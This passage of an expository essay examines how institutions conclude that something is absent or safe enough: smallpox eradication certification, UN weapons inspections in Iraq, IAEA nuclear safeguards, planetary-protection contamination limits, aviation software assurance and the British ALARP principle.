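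The estimate of one in 5 million depends on each patient escaping notice independently of the others, but cases were often missed together. In parts of India, a health officer who reported a case risked punishment, because his superiors took it as proof that he had vaccinated badly, so he might hide a whole outbreak. The campaign got around this by paying for reports, which led junior staff who wanted the money to bypass him. By 1978 the WHO was offering $1,000 for a confirmed case anywhere in the world, and nobody ever collected it.

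The reward also gave supervisors a way to check the searchers. If villagers hadn't heard of it, the search team probably hadn't done its job. In western Africa, teams looked for pockmarks on children's faces. A careful team should have found a few older children with scars from before the disease disappeared, so supervisors suspected any team that found none. Laboratories tested more than 4,200 specimens each year in 1978 and 1979, and none contained the smallpox virus.

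The WHO's own staff had a stake in the result, so they had commissions of outside experts judge whether smallpox was gone. The first commission, for South America, worked badly. A senior Brazilian health official chaired it, its members examined the records superficially, and they recommended that routine vaccination continue as before. For Indonesia, the WHO asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because any remaining smallpox would probably spread to those countries first. Both nominees arrived very doubtful. From then on, a commission could conclude only that it was satisfied, or that it would be satisfied once the country had taken specific steps.

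The searches became more demanding, but the waiting period didn't get longer. The WHO certified only that smallpox had stopped spreading among people, not that every laboratory had destroyed its virus, which nobody could have checked. When virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caused an outbreak in 1978, the experts treated it like an imported case and didn't restart the waiting period.

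The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977, and the experts certified the region free of the disease exactly two years later. Their information was imperfect, since the WHO learned only in 1984 that China had had outbreaks in the mid-1960s, after smallpox had supposedly gone from there. But the conclusion was right, and countries stopped vaccinating. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes the five-year programme that followed, which was partly meant to calm fears that smallpox might return.

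### Iraq's missing weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Instead, Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer, and later said it had destroyed most of the records too. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, the second of two UN inspectorates, describes how hard it was to establish what Iraq had destroyed and when. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995, so the inspectors had good reason not to take its word.

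Much of the UN inspectors' work in Iraq consisted of comparing what the country had made or bought with what it had used or demonstrably destroyed. They listed the difference as "unaccounted for". Inaccurate records can produce such a difference even when nothing is hidden. If a country has made 4,000 tonnes of a chemical and its records are accurate to within 5 percent, up to 200 tonnes can be missing on paper when none exists. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council about an Iraqi document suggesting that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned the Council not to conclude that the agent existed, but he couldn't rule out that it did.

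UNMOVIC tried to keep the demands on Iraq from growing. A 1999 Security Council resolution required Iraq's tasks to be clear and precise, which UNMOVIC took as protection against "moving of the goalposts". UNMOVIC sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggested how Iraq could settle each group. But it admitted that it was often hard to list every kind of proof that would be enough.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003. It found no sign that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes, but the list of open questions got no shorter. Many of those questions were about what had happened to particular weapons in 1991, and inspectors could learn little about that from an empty warehouse in 2003.

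On 19 March Blix presented a work plan built around twelve key tasks. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that the inspectors had left Iraq on 18 March and that the invasion began on 19 March. The Council took no decision on the plan.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons and had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had therefore been telling the truth on the main point but couldn't prove it. The searchers found only a small number of old chemical shells, though they also thought Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart some of the programmes once sanctions ended.

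This kept the matter open for twelve years and gave supporters of an invasion a test that Iraq couldn't pass, but it doesn't explain why the invasion came when it did. UNMOVIC thought that long-term monitoring might make up for questions nobody could settle, and Blix had said that the remaining tasks would take months, not years.

American leaders also had other reasons for war. In 1998 Congress had made it official US policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein's government. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and that sending inspectors back would provide no assurance, so he was not waiting for proof that the weapons were absent. Paul Wolfowitz, then the deputy defence secretary, later said that officials had settled on the weapons as the one reason for war that everyone in the government could agree on. The attacks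 of September 2001 had probably also made many officials less willing to accept doubt. Iraq's inability to prove that it had no such weapons seems to have mattered more to the public argument for the war than to the motive.

### What nuclear inspectors conclude

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) promises only "credible assurance" of this, because absolute assurance is impossible.

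The IAEA plans its inspections of declared material so that, if a state had diverted a given amount, inspectors would have a 90, 50 or 20 percent chance of detecting it, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. It plans its work on undeclared material only in "more general terms". Inspectors can't take a fair sample of secret sites across a whole country as they can of a store whose contents are on a list.

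IAEA analysts compare a state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images and other information, and follow up anything that doesn't fit. If they find no indication of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material or activities, the IAEA draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities.

How much inspectors learn from finding no signs of a secret programme depends on how likely they were to find signs if one existed. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a state has such a programme. If inspectors would notice signs of it within a year 90 percent of the time, a year without signs lowers that chance to about 0.5 percent. If they would notice only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. The IAEA gives no detection probability for undeclared sites, so nobody can turn the broader conclusion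 into a level of confidence.

The demands on states have grown. Carlson (2006) explains in *Experience and Challenges in WMD Treaty Verification* that inspectors used to visit only certain points in declared facilities, because experts assumed that few states could afford a separate secret programme and that one would be easy to detect. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had one. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Even so, a dissident group exposed much of Iran's secret programme by naming the sites, and Libya's came to light because intelligence agencies learned of a shipment of parts.

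The IAEA can also cut back routine inspections once it has drawn the broader conclusion for a state. For a state still under evaluation, the agency may say only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that for 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the same agreements.

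Sometimes an institution draws no conclusion. IAEA (2026) explains that inspectors have had no access to the Iranian facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025, so they can't verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) calls this uranium "unaccounted for", the phrase Blix used about Iraq. But inspectors in Iran had verified the material before they lost access, whereas some of Iraq's missing weapons were only inferred from a gap in the records.

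### Keeping other worlds clean

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, has turned this into a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that a mission delivers a living microbe to a place where it can grow. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) traces the figure to 1964 and notes that the historical literature doesn't record the reason for it. COSPAR has a stricter limit for some samples brought back to Earth. According to *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (2019), the chance that such a sample includes even one unsterilised particle 10 nanometres or more across must be below one in a million.

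To check a mission against the limit of one in 10,000, engineers have used a formula by Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman. They start with the number of microbes on the spacecraft, then multiply it by the fractions that survive cleaning, the journey and radiation, and by the chances of reaching a suitable place and growing there. A worked example from 2000 for Europa, a moon of Jupiter that probably has an ocean under its ice, gave a result of 3.8 in 100,000.

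A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, rejected this method. Biologists can grow fewer than 1 percent of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature, so the standard test, which counts what grows in a dish, may miss most of the microbes on board. If the true number were a thousand times the estimate, 3.8 in 100,000 would become 3.8 in 100.

The committee also objected that the factors depend on one another. Suppose one microbe in 1,000 survives the radiation on the way to Jupiter. Those survivors are the toughest, and perhaps nearly all of them would also survive the radiation around Europa. Multiplying by one in 1,000 a second time would then make the estimated number of survivors about a thousand times too low. Dependence can also make the result too high. If a spacecraft carries 1,000 living microbes and has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting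 a spot connected to the ocean, multiplying the two numbers gives 0.1. But the microbes all land together, so the chance of contamination is at most one in 10,000.

The committee proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead. Do current data indicate that

1. the destination has no liquid water?
2. it lacks an element that life needs?
3. physical conditions there are too extreme for life?
4. it has no usable chemical energy?
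5. the chance of reaching a habitable place within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000?
6. too few complex nutrients are present for damaged microbes to survive?
7. five hours at 60°C would kill every microbe that could grow there?

If all the answers are "no", engineers have to heat the entire spacecraft to more than 110°C for 30 hours, or the space agency may have to cancel the mission. If at least one answer is "yes", they don't have to heat the entire spacecraft, although a "yes" to the last question still means heating some parts.

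This avoids multiplying doubtful numbers, but somebody must still decide how strong the data must be to "indicate" something, and the fifth question keeps the old limit. A single mistaken "yes" is also enough to release a mission. If the right answer to every question is "no", and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a mistaken "yes", the chance of wrongly releasing the mission is about 7 percent. The heating is probably the scheme's best feature, because it gives engineers something definite to do when the evidence falls short.

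The numerical limit is still in use. JUICE, a European spacecraft on its way to Jupiter, will fly past Europa twice. *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (2026) explains that the team wanted to avoid lengthy analyses, so it relied entirely on a low probability of hitting Europa. If a crash is unlikely enough, the mission meets the limit no matter how many microbes would survive, so the calculation depends on orbits, which engineers understand much better than they do microbes.

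This won't work for people on Mars, who will bring microbes with them. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) still uses the Sagan-Coleman formula but predicts that policies will have to change drastically for crewed missions.

### Rules for writing software

Regulators require some airliner systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can show by testing that a program meets that limit. Developers have instead followed guidelines called DO-178B and, more recently, their successor, DO-178C. These list tasks, such as tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, reviewing it independently and testing every decision the program can make, with more tasks for software whose failure would have worse effects. A developer who completes them can get approval without showing that the software meets the limit.

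Littlewood and Strigini's unkind summary of this approach is that regulators demand a very low failure probability, then settle for some other, inadequate method because nobody can prove that a system achieves it. Some readers called this a caricature. But good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable program, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody has collected the evidence that would show how much it helps, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" of a program turns out to be false.

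They think regulators could set a looser requirement for some systems, at least early in their use, and openly treat this as a choice about how much risk to accept. Others drew the opposite lesson from their work, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate that software meets the requirement, regulators were right to approve it without a demonstration.

Defenders of the current practice can also point to airliners' good safety record. Few if any crashes have happened because software didn't meet its specification. Even in the two 737 MAX crashes, the software met its specification, but the specification was flawed.

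This is good evidence that aviation as a whole keeps such failures rare, but weaker evidence about any particular program. Even a billion flight hours without a software failure would support, at 95 percent confidence, only a limit of about three failures per billion hours. The record also reflects the work of pilots, backup systems and authorities who ground aircraft when something goes wrong. The methods may well be excellent, but the record doesn't separate their contribution from that of these other safeguards.

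### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about the death of a coal miner, the Court of Appeal said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

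British regulators combine this deliberately lopsided test with an upper and a lower limit. They normally treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below about one in a million, they seldom ask for further reductions. Between the two limits, the duty holder has to keep making improvements until the test no longer justifies the next one.

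After the argument over the Sizewell B software, an official study group considered a matching rule for confidence. Bishop and colleagues, writing in 2011, recount one suggestion that people should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP, that a system is as safe as it needs to be. Nobody had adopted the rule by then, but Britain's revised principles for nuclear safety did call for independent "confidence-building", including a full check of the finished software by people who don't work for its suppliers.

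Under ACARP, an assessor would keep gathering evidence until the cost of the next piece was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This bias towards getting more evidence needn't add much work. The pandemic agent stopped after six reviews when it weighed cost and benefit equally, and it would stop after nine if "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit.

However, an agent can become as confident as is practicable and still not be very confident, because its reviewers may all miss the same flaw. Similarly, a risk can be as low as is practicable and still be too high, so ALARP sets an upper limit on risk. ACARP would need a minimum level of confidence, below which the activity couldn't go ahead however hard everyone had tried.

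### Why some cases closed

Smallpox could survive only by making more people visibly ill, so each month without a new case strengthened the evidence that it was gone. But a tank of nerve agent can sit in a bunker without making anybody ill, and the questions about Iraq's weapons became harder to answer as records disappeared and memories faded.

The people asking for evidence also had to be willing to accept it. Smallpox commissions had to name the steps that would satisfy them, and governments wanted an answer because they could then stop paying for vaccination. UNMOVIC drew up a similar list for Iraq, but the American government had never agreed to accept completion of the list as enough. Wanting to reach a conclusion also has dangers. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators all want new aircraft to fly, which may be one reason they accept a list of completed tasks in place of a risk figure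 that nobody can demonstrate.

Growing demands for evidence can be justified. The WHO made its searches stricter after a superficial review in South America, and the IAEA asked for wider access after missing a secret programme. Both were responding to real weaknesses, and a willing government could meet the new requirements. By contrast, even a willing Iraqi government couldn't have produced records that it had destroyed.
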